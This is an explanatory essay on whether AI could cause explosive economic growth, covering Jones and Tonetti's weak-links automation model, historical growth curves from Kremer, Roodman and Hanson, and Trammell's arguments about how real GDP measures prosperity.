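Jones and Tonetti first looked at the past to find out how fast machines take over tasks. In their model, production requires every task on a long list. Either a machine or a person can do each task, and businesses choose whichever is cheaper. The list stays the same while the methods change. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor steered by satellite.

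In the model, automation adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens. A business replaces a worker with a machine just when the two cost the same, so the switch saves no money. The benefit comes later, because machines improve faster than people, and once a machine does the task, productivity at that task grows at the machine's pace.

Official statistics don't record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. For each industry, they asked it to list 100 or 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that the industry already needed decades ago. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did in various years and averaged the answers. For the private sector as a whole, the averages were 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human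 tasks each year.

As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones and so strengthen those links. In the model, this raises labour productivity by at least 1.7/(1 − σ) per cent a year, or 2.4% if σ is 0.3. But on the measure Jones and Tonetti use, labour productivity grew by only 2.3% a year. That leaves about −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and all other progress combined. TFP nevertheless grew by 1.2% a year. Since capital earned 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to account for that growth.

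This step requires assuming that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks still left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

Finally, they asked what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines and people went on improving at their historical rates. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, and the other two thirds would have held back output. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, so the machines' progress would have contributed less and less to growth. At least 87% of the private sector's TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The figure is 28% for agriculture, and 57% for car making with automation stopped in 1987.

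The 87% figure is much less reliable than it looks. With σ at 0.1, it drops to 57%. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower limit on the machines' lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which removes most of the case for automation as the main source of growth. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. Some of the prompts may also need revision. The one for the car industry refers to "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task, presumably a leftover from the prompt for agriculture.

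### One model, two futures

For their projections, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model, funded by a fixed share of output. New ideas make machines much better and people slightly better. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. They set β, the parameter for diminishing returns to research, at 3, in line with the estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti also assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a number they chose by introspection.

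In one simulation, AI continues past patterns, and machines improve relative to people by 3.6 percentage points a year, as they have in the private sector since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would be if growth had stayed at 2%. Part of this small acceleration comes from assuming that an unexplained drag on productivity of 0.6% a year, chosen to fit the past, slowly fades to zero.

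In the other simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines' productivity has grown 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people's. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, twice the actual rate, then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. That date assumes that the break with the past has already happened, and a later break would delay the singularity.

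Both simulations use the same equations and the same σ, and differ only in how fast ideas improve machines. Growth rises gradually from year to year in both. This suggests that ordinary and extreme growth can be two outcomes of the same process.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation in three variants: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. If past patterns continue, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years and then diverge completely. Growth keeps accelerating under full automation, but if people permanently keep some tasks, it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, which is well below today's rate. If machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks and people had to do the other 5%,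 output would rise to only 3.6 times its starting level with σ at 0.3.

In the variant where human tasks dwindle but never vanish, the exponent B from the growth equation determines which side of the line the economy falls on. If past patterns continue, B is −0.05, and growth rises very slowly toward a constant 19% a year, provided the population keeps growing by 1% a year. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, B is 1.06. With growth starting at 4.2%, the simple formula for the time to a singularity then gives about 23 years, but the full model gives about 40 because machines must first take over the weak links.

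Jones and Tonetti keep revising these numbers. The figures so far come from Version 0.4 of their paper, dated 29 March 2026. Their January slides used a σ of 0.5:

| | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | 134% | 87% |
| Machines' lead over people, points a year (at least) | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Income in 2060 compared with constant growth at the starting rate, if past patterns continue | 19% higher (starting rate 1.4%) | 13% higher (starting rate 2%) |
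| B, if past patterns continue | 0.40 | −0.05 |

The January loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. The change to 87% comes entirely from the lower σ, since the chatbot's estimate of the automation rate stayed the same. As the last row shows, the economy that continues past patterns is on the runaway side of the line in the January version and on the other side in the March version, but in both its income in 2060 is less than a fifth above what constant growth at the starting rate would give. Which side of the line the economy is on therefore hardly affects the forecast for at least the next few decades.

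The historical data also could not settle which side of the line the economy is on. An approximation in the March version gives a B of zero when σ is 0.3 and machines take over 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year. The chatbot's estimate of the past rate is almost the same, at 1.7%.

Jones changed the numbers again in a talk on 1 May. Growth is slightly faster if past patterns continue, with income 15% above trend at the point where the March version has 13%. The computer-industry case, which he now called "Moore's Law everywhere", sped up more. Its growth in 2040 is 13% instead of just under 10%, even though σ had fallen to 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post by the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey.

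### Two readings of a steady past

Jones's essay for a wider audience, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026, sets out two scenarios. In one, AI speeds up growth. Within a decade or so, AI agents do most coding, and better software leads to better agents. Billions of virtual research assistants, each working a hundred times as fast as a person, then automate most cognitive work and invent better chips, robots and medicines. The robots take over physical work.

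In the other scenario, AI is business as usual. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet each transformed the US economy, yet income per person grew by about 2% a year throughout. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them, and AI may likewise keep it at 2% for a while longer. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible.

We can't tell from a steady growth rate whether the inventions of the past 150 years added to growth or merely prevented its decline, because we never see what would have happened without them. Judging by the record, though, a technology can improve enormously fast without raising growth by a similar amount. People have about 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as the best computers of the early 1970s had, but they are not 100 million times as productive. In the essay's abstract, Jones gives the example of matrix calculations. Computers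 finish these almost instantly, but people still have to choose which ones to run.

Jones's view lies between the scenarios. He thinks runaway growth is possible but would develop slowly, because the large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a US defence agency's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

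### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

Weak links slow growth only while they last, so the strongest replies to Jones and Tonetti concern how quickly those links will disappear. When σ is below 1, AI's progress at a fixed set of tasks makes those tasks cheaper and shrinks their share of spending, which weakens every feedback loop that runs through them. Automating more tasks has the opposite effect, so the runaway growth that Davidson and colleagues find requires automation to advance fast enough to offset the weakening.

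The equations of Jones and Tonetti allow a rough estimate of how fast automation would have to be. Once capital's share of income has settled, income per person grows at the rate at which people improve plus x/(1 − σ), where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For income to grow by 30% a year with σ at 0.3, x would have to be about 18%. Machines would then take over half of the remaining human work about every four years, roughly ten times the historical pace. With σ at 0.2, x would have to be about 21%. A constant x sustains only a constant growth rate, so x would have to keep rising for growth to keep accelerating.

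McCluskey thinks automation will be at least that fast. He expects robots that can do general-purpose work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. In his view, AI broke with the historical trend about a decade ago, when systems built for single tasks gave way to systems whose learning carries over between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on doing some jobs for decades, such as rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class, but McCluskey expects AI to be better than people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires.

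This is mostly a disagreement about inputs. McCluskey says his assumptions should produce his forecast when put into Jones's model, and that seems right. His evidence is stronger for cognitive work, where he cites the rapidly increasing length of tasks AI can complete, than for physical work, where he simply claims the pattern carries over. He also argues that the slow growth in the projections comes almost entirely from the low σ rather than the rate of automation. The two March simulations suggest otherwise, since σ is 0.3 in both and one still reaches a singularity by 2060.

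McCluskey goes too far when he adds that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. He himself expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and an essential input that is hard to expand holds back output whether or not it is human. The kind of bottleneck would change, since more investment can build power stations but can't make people improve faster. Conversable Economist mentions land and natural resources as limits that AI won't remove, along with the time that organisations and governments need to adapt.

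In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) criticised the January version of the model itself. He noted that little in it is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. The model has one stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task on a fixed schedule, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a solution would be worth most. The criticism is fair, but companies have always had this incentive, so the historical rate of automation already reflects it. The objection therefore succeeds only if AI makes it easier to aim research at bottlenecks.

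Coey's point about self-improvement is harder to answer. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. It applies its economy-wide β of 3 to everything, including chips and software. Davidson and colleagues get most of their feedback from those two fields, where they put β much lower. Jones and Tonetti's model therefore leaves out the fastest feedback loop, and its slow projections are no evidence that this loop is weak.

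Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that investment can expand, since AI is becoming something like a digital worker in software engineering. More of them would directly ease the shortage of human labour. He also questions the assumption that each task is done either by a machine or by a person. If AI helps people work faster at the tasks they keep, weak links get stronger long before anyone automates them. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, people improve by 0.5% a year. If AI tools raised that to 3%, growth would rise by 2.5 percentage points with no further automation. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building models with them.

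### Dividing research among many workers

Most forecasts of extreme growth have AI researchers in enormous numbers, so it matters how well research divides among them. Two teams may make the same discovery, or one may need a result that the other hasn't found yet. Growth models allow for this by raising research effort R to a power λ:

$$g_A \propto A^{-\beta} R^{\lambda}$$

Having a hundred times as many researchers makes technology advance a hundred times as fast if λ is 1, at least at first, but only ten times as fast if λ is 0.5.

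We can't infer λ from the history of steady growth alone. When growth is steady, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, so λ = 1 with β = 3 fits the record as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 1.5. Both pairs also put the line between steady and runaway growth in the same place, because the line depends on the same ratio. But they imply very different effects from a sudden, large increase in AI researchers. Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year and the number of researchers jumps a hundredfold and then stays constant. Technology then doubles in a little over two years if λ is 1, but takes about twelve years if λ is 0.5.

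Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1, which assumes that no research effort is wasted, so their slow projections do not come from difficulty in dividing up research. Coey suggests that AI might raise λ by helping scientists direct their efforts, but the model already assumes they do this perfectly.

Some steps in research can't be done in parallel. If a fifth of the time needed to develop a drug goes into waiting to see how patients respond, even an unlimited number of researchers could finish at most five times as fast. Making each AI researcher think a hundred times as fast wouldn't raise that limit, because the patients would respond no sooner. To get past it, researchers would need a substitute for the trial, such as an accurate enough simulation. Even with that limit, a fivefold speed-up would be far outside the experience of the past 150 years.

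## What the long historical record shows

Rich countries have grown steadily for 150 years, but over longer periods the growth rate has changed enormously. Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so population is a fair guide to total output. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) estimated that world population grew by less than 0.001% a year in the 190,000 years before farming, 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and 0.07% a year from then until 1600. World output now grows by about 3% a year.

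Some economists see these rates as points on a single accelerating curve. Extreme growth would then arrive gradually, as the continuation of a process that is thousands of years old. Others see separate regimes, each with its own growth rate, and a jump from one to the next. In that case a line does divide ordinary growth from extreme growth, and the economy could cross it within a few years after a long period of steady growth.

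### One accelerating curve

Kremer's model combines two older ideas. The first, from Malthus, is that when technology improves, people have more surviving children until the larger population has the same income per person as before. The second is that everyone has some small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. If land earns a third of all income, technology that is 1% better can support 3% more people. Together, these ideas imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, which is the growth equation with B equal to 1 and population in place of output.

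The data seemed to fit the theory. In Kremer's regressions, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year. When he let the exponent on population vary, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4.

He also found a natural experiment in the rising seas that cut several regions off from one another around 10,000 BC. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans reached them.

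| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while Tasmania lacked even the boomerangs and bone tools of mainland Australia. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. The chance of five regions falling into this order at random is 1 in 120.

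This is good evidence that size helps, but weak evidence for the exact equation. To reproduce the density of the Old World, Kremer had to make growth more than six times as sensitive to population as in his own regressions. With that change, the model predicted only a sixth of the actual density of the Americas. Large continents also differ from small islands in other ways, such as the number of plant and animal species that people can domesticate.

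In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) applied the same reasoning to GWP. His series starts in 10,000 BC with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. He added random shocks and a constant rate of decay to the growth equation. In his model, shocks arrive at every moment and change all later growth, as a plague or an early invention would, whereas ordinary curve-fitting treats each observation as a chance departure from a smooth path. He then looked for the parameter values that made the recorded history most probable.

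The best value of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC vary widely. One reaches infinite output by 3000 BC, and others have not reached it by AD 5000. Half of those that start in 2019 reach it by 2047. With other choices of data, B falls between 0.43 and 0.63, and the median date moves to 2041 or 2060.

The curve fits history as a whole well, but it fits the last two centuries badly. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman refitted the model to the data before each date and checked where the next observation fell among the predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions. If the model were right, three given observations in a row would all be that high about once in a thousand times. The four observations since 1990 were low compared with the predictions.

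The date of 2047 shows the same problem. With B at 0.55, output can become infinite within 28 years of 2019 only if it is already growing by about 6.5% a year. But world output took 19 years to double before 2019, which is 3.7% a year, and from that rate the same curve reaches infinity about two decades after 2047.

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite either. When he added natural resources that economic activity depletes to his model, the takeoff in one simulation turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could either take off or collapse.

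### A series of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) extended the same history back two million years and described it as three periods of exponential growth.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Growth per year | Factor by which it raised output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 480 |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 190 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | at least 590 so far |

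In this account, a new mode begins as a small, fast-growing sector that barely affects total growth for a long time. Suppose a sector doubling every year makes up 1% of an economy whose other 99% grows by 3% a year. Total growth is then about 4%. Five years later, the sector makes up 22% of the economy, and total growth is 24%. Hanson's historical example is the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double.

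In Hanson's formula, a new mode of growth can either replace the old one or depend on it, so total output isn't always a simple sum of sectors. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, which made the transition to farming sharp. The industrial transition was slow because industry and farming complemented each other. In a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson says that each transition took less time than the economy had taken to double under the previous mode.

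The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next growth mode brought a similar speedup, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. In Hanson's illustration, such a mode first raises growth noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

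The forecast of a doubling time in weeks depends on only three ratios, and one of them compares early human output with the growth of animal brains, which isn't economic growth. A simpler version of the model, which adds up four exponentials, gives a next doubling time between two and a half weeks and four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, below the usual threshold for explosive growth. Hanson also became more cautious. In the draft of May 2000, Hanson wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century, but in the abstract of the later version, only that the record "weakly suggests" one.

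Hanson's preferred version also predicted too much growth. It puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when growth should have been about 5.7% a year, the average of the farming and industrial rates, and still rising. Actual growth in ordinary years around then was about 3%. The leading curve and the leading sequence of modes describe history differently, but both failed to predict the slowdown of recent decades.

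### How much the ancient figures can bear

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI and its governance, examined whether growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found almost no support for this in data from before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The published series usually agree to within 30%, but Roodman points out that later authors copied and adjusted earlier figures.

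Whether population growth sped up after the year 1 depends heavily on the population estimate for that year. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. If the figure for the year 1 were 231 million, or 36% higher, population would have grown at the same average rate before and after that date. That change is within the error range of plus or minus 75% that Roodman uses for that year.

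When Roodman fitted his model only to data from before a cutoff date, the calculation often failed to converge on an answer if the cutoff was earlier than about 1500. This result undermines a popular version of the story, told in the blogger Scott Alexander's post *1960*, in which an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist with modern methods could already have predicted infinite growth around the early twenty-first century.

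Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data. Some archaeologists use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each century as a proxy for population. These series tend to show separate bursts of growth in different regions, and Garfinkel considered the best of them weak evidence against a smooth acceleration. In his comments, Paul Christiano doubted that the series could settle much, because changes in how people live also affect the remains they leave.

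Christiano accepted that the figure for the year 1 was too uncertain to use, but he thought that removing it left the acceleration story about as likely as before. Growth was clearly slower before farming and clearly faster after 1500, and fitting three separate exponentials takes more adjustable numbers than fitting one curve. Garfinkel thought the rise after 1500 couldn't settle the question, because every theory of the Industrial Revolution is designed to explain it. Only the trend before 1500 can distinguish between the theories, and the data for that period are the worst.

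Garfinkel also doubted the mechanism. Early farmers increased output by clearing land and spreading existing crops as well as by inventing things. He found that Kremer's model may not predict hyperbolic growth with newer estimates of a key parameter. This is because the exponent on population in Kremer's general formula is λ minus β times land's share of income, where λ measures how well research divides among many people and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, the modern US estimate, the exponent is −0.03 when land earns a third of income, so growth doesn't accelerate. When land earns a tenth, the exponent is 0.69 and growth is strongly hyperbolic.

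Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any B above 0 leads to a singularity. Garfinkel conceded that B above 0 was the more important hypothesis. Garfinkel's regression on population before 1700 gave a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which rules out Kremer's value of 1 but fits both plain exponential growth and a fairly strong acceleration. The record before industry is therefore too poor to show whether growth followed a curve or a series of jumps.

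A smooth curve and a series of growth modes also lead to similar long-run forecasts. Roodman noted that if modes keep succeeding one another at Hanson's pace, each far faster than the last, the sequence also ends in a singularity. *A note on historical economic growth*, by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, reaches a similar view, that if history turned out to be a series of modes, the case for explosive growth this century would be somewhat weaker but its conclusions would be about the same. The two readings differ more in how much warning they give. On a smooth curve, growth passes through 5% and 10% on its way to 30%, with years in between. In Hanson's illustration, growth in the year before the transition becomes noticeable is less than half a per cent above its usual rate, which is too small a difference to detect.

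### Why the acceleration stopped

Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Kremer's fuller model explains why. While technology improved slowly, population grew fast enough to keep income per person near subsistence. But a larger population speeds up technological progress, and there is a limit to how fast people can have children, so technology eventually outpaced population and incomes rose. At first, higher incomes sped up population growth because fewer people died. Beyond a certain income, births fell because parents' time became more valuable, women's wages rose and children needed more education. Worldwide, women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s.

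Labour dropped out of the feedback loop when births stopped following income. Kremer shows that one set of parameters can account for growth both before and after that change. With λ at 1.2 and β at 0.6, the model gives population growth proportional to population while births follow income. When population instead grows by a steady 1% a year, the same equations give steady technology growth of 2% a year.

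By Kremer's account, growth per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. In the United States, it has stayed close to 2% ever since. This steadiness is harder to explain than the earlier acceleration. Roodman shows that steady growth almost never occurs when every input, including technology and population, depends on output. Standard models produce steady growth because their designers assume that some input grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model.

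Charles Jones proposed population growth as that outside source, because it has roots in biology. But population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while economic growth per person barely changed. Defenders can answer that the number of researchers kept growing anyway, because more people went into research and more countries took part. This seems the most plausible account, but it makes the steadiness of economic growth partly a coincidence.

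Steady automation of the kind Aghion and colleagues describe could also keep growth constant. Kremer suggested that something other than invention may have become the main limit on growth, or that the apparent stability reflects problems in measuring technological change. Roodman finds it hard to rule out that the steady period is a century-long pause in a longer acceleration, or the start of a decline. Two centuries of data from the leading economies can't distinguish these accounts, because each predicts roughly the growth that occurred.

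The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that growth rates have already peaked, and the figures for world output fit that view. World output grew by almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates Roodman uses. Output has more than quadrupled since then, so with B at 0.55 the growth rate should have more than doubled, to about 11%. Instead it has fallen to about 3%. This is the strongest evidence against the single curve because it comes from the period with the best data.

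An earlier long slowdown in growth proved temporary, though, if the ancient figures can be trusted at all. In Kremer's table, population grew by 0.14% a year in the centuries after 1000 BC and did not exceed that rate until after AD 1000. Between those dates, population multiplied fivefold, slightly more than world output has since 1973. An observer in AD 900 could have said on similar grounds that growth had peaked.

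Kremer identifies a difference between the present slowdown and earlier ones that supports Vinding's view. Wars, plagues and collapsing empires caused the earlier slowdowns, and growth recovered when they passed. The present slowdown comes from rising income, which continues, so it will probably last unless something replaces the lost link between output and the supply of people who have ideas. AI workers could replace it, but no past period contains anything like them.

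### Whether another jump is due

The historical record shows that the growth rate is not fixed. It rose more than tenfold between 1700 and the twentieth century, and it had probably risen by a larger factor when farming began. So the fact that growth of 2% or 3% a year has lasted for several generations is not enough reason to expect it to continue.

Estimating the probability of another rise from so few cases is much harder. The discussion of Garfinkel's paper was partly about how to count the cases. Christiano expects the wait before an acceleration to depend on how fast the economy is already growing, so he counts in doublings of output, whereas Garfinkel's regressions give every year of history the same weight.

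The estimated chance of another jump in growth depends heavily on whether past jumps are counted per year or per doubling of output. If farming and industry count as two jumps in the 12,000 years since 10,000 BC, the chance of another in the next century is under 2%. But output has doubled only about 15 times over that period, and at 3% growth it will double about four more times in a century. Two jumps in 15 doublings make the chance of another roughly 40%.

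Counting in doublings makes sense if growth itself creates the conditions for the next jump, for example by paying for more research. That was plausible when more output also led to more people. Whether it is still true depends on what today's economy can turn its output into, which we can't infer from the dates of two past revolutions.

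## Whether real GDP can show the difference

The usual threshold for explosive growth is a rate of real GDP growth, and the search for a line between ordinary and extreme growth has so far relied on that measure without question. But real GDP may not show the difference, because economists construct it in a way that could hide an enormous acceleration in technology, and because a catastrophe could come before the economy had time to speed up.

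### When the average measures something

The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, sets out when real GDP growth, a spending-weighted average of growth across goods, tracks how well off people are. Everyone must have the same tastes, and those tastes must be homothetic, meaning that a person with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything. Rich and poor then divide their spending in the same proportions. People buy each good until its price matches what one more unit is worth to them, so if a good takes 20% of spending, 1% more of it makes people 0.2% better off, on a scale where doubling every good doubles the score. Adding up these gains across all goods gives exactly the formula for real GDP growth.

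Real tastes are different. A starving person spends almost everything on food, while a billionaire spends almost nothing on it. As people get richer, the spending shares that serve as weights in real GDP shift, so the order in which goods become plentiful affects total growth. Suppose people split their spending evenly between food and concerts. Once they have more food, they spend 60% on concerts, but having more concerts doesn't change the shares. If food grows by 10% one year and concerts by 10% the next, real GDP rises by roughly 0.5 × 10% + 0.6 × 10% = 11%. If concerts grow first, it rises by about 10%, even though people end up with the same amounts of both.

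Specialists in index numbers have known about this path dependence since the 1970s. Fixing the weights at one year's prices would remove it but make the index even more misleading. In Trammell's example, the oceans turn into orange juice. An index that valued the juice at the previous year's price would show an enormous boom, even though the only benefit was free juice for people near a beach.

### Food and string quartets

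In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) use an economy with two goods to show how misleading real GDP can be. At first people produce only food, and their productivity rises by 5% a year, so real GDP also grows by 5%. Then someone invents the string quartet, and productivity in quartets rises by only 1% a year. There is a limit to the satisfaction anyone can get from food, or from music, in a day. As food becomes plentiful, each additional apple adds less value, and people spend a larger share of their money on music. When quartets take half of all spending, real GDP growth is down to 3%. At 90% it is 1.4%, and in the long run it approaches 1%.

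Inventing the quartet has made people better off, but it has cut measured growth by up to four fifths. After a century, real GDP is 132 times its starting level at 5% growth and 2.7 times at 1%, so the world without music would appear almost fifty times richer. If people later lost the quartets, real GDP would fall further. They would then have only the same food as people who had never heard a quartet, yet their recorded GDP would be lower.

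As with weak links, slow-growing goods come to dominate spending, but here nobody needs those goods; people lived without quartets before. The mechanism also works after machines have taken over every task, as long as the machines' owners and customers keep finding new things to want.

GDP seems reliable, Trammell argues, because it does track prosperity in the comparisons people usually make. Countries with higher GDP are better places to live, and so, on the whole, are years and centuries with higher GDP. But these comparisons don't show whether people would be better off in the possible future with higher GDP. Suppose food output can grow by 5% a year, output of the next good to be invented by 5/2%, the next by 5/3%, and so on. An economy that stops inventing after n goods ends up growing by 5/n% a year. The more goods it invents, the better off its people are, but the slower its GDP ends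 up growing. Within each of these possible histories, richer years still have higher GDP.

The example gets its result by assuming that later goods grow more slowly, which, as Trammell admits, isn't always true. Semiconductors are newer than musical performances and have improved far faster. But he gives two reasons why variety could slow growth in practice. Researchers have to divide their effort among more goods, and if producers learn by doing, they learn slowly while a good is still expensive and they make little of it. Both reasons are plausible, but we can't tell from them how much variety would slow growth.

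### A world where everything becomes free

Trammell's most extreme model has an endless sequence of goods, each of which becomes free on a set date. Before that date, a good's price equals the time left until it is free. People can get only a limited benefit from any one good, so they take unlimited amounts of the free ones and spend their money on those that will become free soonest. With the numbers he chooses, they buy only goods that will become free in less than one period. The table shows a good during its last period before it becomes free, with weights relative to an average of 1.

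| Time until free | Price | Quantity bought | Growth of quantity | Weight in spending | Growth × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1,055% | 0.38 | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 289% | 1.39 | 400% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 434% | 0.92 | 400% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 2,171% | 0.18 | 400% |

The quantity of every good eventually reaches a singularity, but by then people spend almost nothing on it. Each stage contributes equally to real GDP growth, which stays at 400% per period forever. The period can be any length, so if a good takes 200 years to go from its first sale to being free, real GDP grows at a steady 2% a year.

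Books already behave a little like this. Anyone can open unlimited copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free, and if people consumed only old stories, the growth rate of every good would already have exploded. But people buy new books instead. Trammell tentatively suggests that the same process explains why growth at the frontier has been so steady since birth rates fell. When births rose with income, growth mostly meant more copies of one thing, the human body, but since then it has mostly meant new kinds of goods.

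The model doesn't show that GDP would hide an acceleration, however, because progress in it is steady. Goods become free at a constant pace, and people's satisfaction rises by the same amount every period. If AI sped up the whole process tenfold, so that a good went from first sale to free in 20 years instead of 200, GDP growth would rise from 2% to 20%. GDP would hide an acceleration only if AI sped up the invention of new goods more than the improvement of existing ones. Trammell's account of researchers spreading themselves over more goods shows how that could happen. If AI multiplied research effort by ten and the number of goods by twenty, each good would improve half as fast as before, and real GDP growth would halve.

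GDP can also surge while people gain very little. In Trammell's model, a person with five units of a good already has 99% of the satisfaction it can give, so a thousandfold increase would add less than 1%. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died at 58 of an infection that about $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today (Trammell and Jones, quoted in Pethokoukis, *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*). More of the goods available in 1836 would not have saved him. If robots made ever more of today's goods but invented nothing, the economy would grow explosively and people would eventually gain little from it.

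### Growth at the speed of octopuses

Trammell also gives an argument against his own conclusion. If tastes were homothetic, an economy of robots that build robots would grow faster and faster as technology improved, until the number of robots that one robot can build in a year reached a physical limit. Octopuses, which are fairly intelligent, can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. Trammell thinks machines could probably multiply much faster, because they could divide the work along a supply chain, while each octopus egg has to develop into a whole octopus by itself.

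With a saving rate of 20%, growth would be a fifth of that, or 50,000-fold in a year. That is more than a million times today's percentage rate, but the percentage makes it sound stranger than it is. Output would double about every 23 days instead of every 23 years, roughly 370 times as fast. Hanson extrapolated an even shorter doubling time from past growth modes. No such rate could last, because if all the descendants of a one-kilogram octopus survived and bred at this pace, they would outweigh the Earth in about five years.

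Another argument for extreme growth is that robots working a hundred times as fast as people could get through the next thousand years of economic history in ten. Trammell finds this argument powerful but sees two gaps in it. Some discoveries have to wait for others, however many machines are working. Robots might also change the course of economic history by introducing many new goods, with the output of each growing slowly.

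He thinks there is roughly a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply will hold GDP back for good before growth has risen tenfold. This could be natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, fast transport routes, some aspects of governance or the human touch. In the remaining two thirds of cases, robots (or goods that can replace everything else) take over fully, but in a quarter of those cases he expects growth to peak at no more than ten times today's rate. He therefore gives even odds (1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2) that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate, which is about the usual threshold for explosive growth. Given full automation, his middle 50% range for peak growth is from ten times to a trillion times today's rate.

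These are guesses, and Trammell presents them that way. Unusually, many of the futures in the slow half are not slow in any ordinary sense, because some of the limits he lists would hold back only measured GDP. A government that banned the renting of beaches would make people worse off but allow GDP to grow explosively, just as a ban on string quartets would. Most economists who doubt explosive growth point to work that machines can't do, but Trammell's reasons for doubt would apply even if machines could do all of it.

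### Christiano's doubling test

A different worry is that AI might transform the world before the change shows up in GDP. Paul Christiano proposed a test for whether the transition will be gradual. He predicted that world output would complete a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and a doubling over eight years before the first two-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, which nobody could overlook. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a gradual transition matters because people can then see what is coming, test AIs slightly weaker than humans, and win government support.

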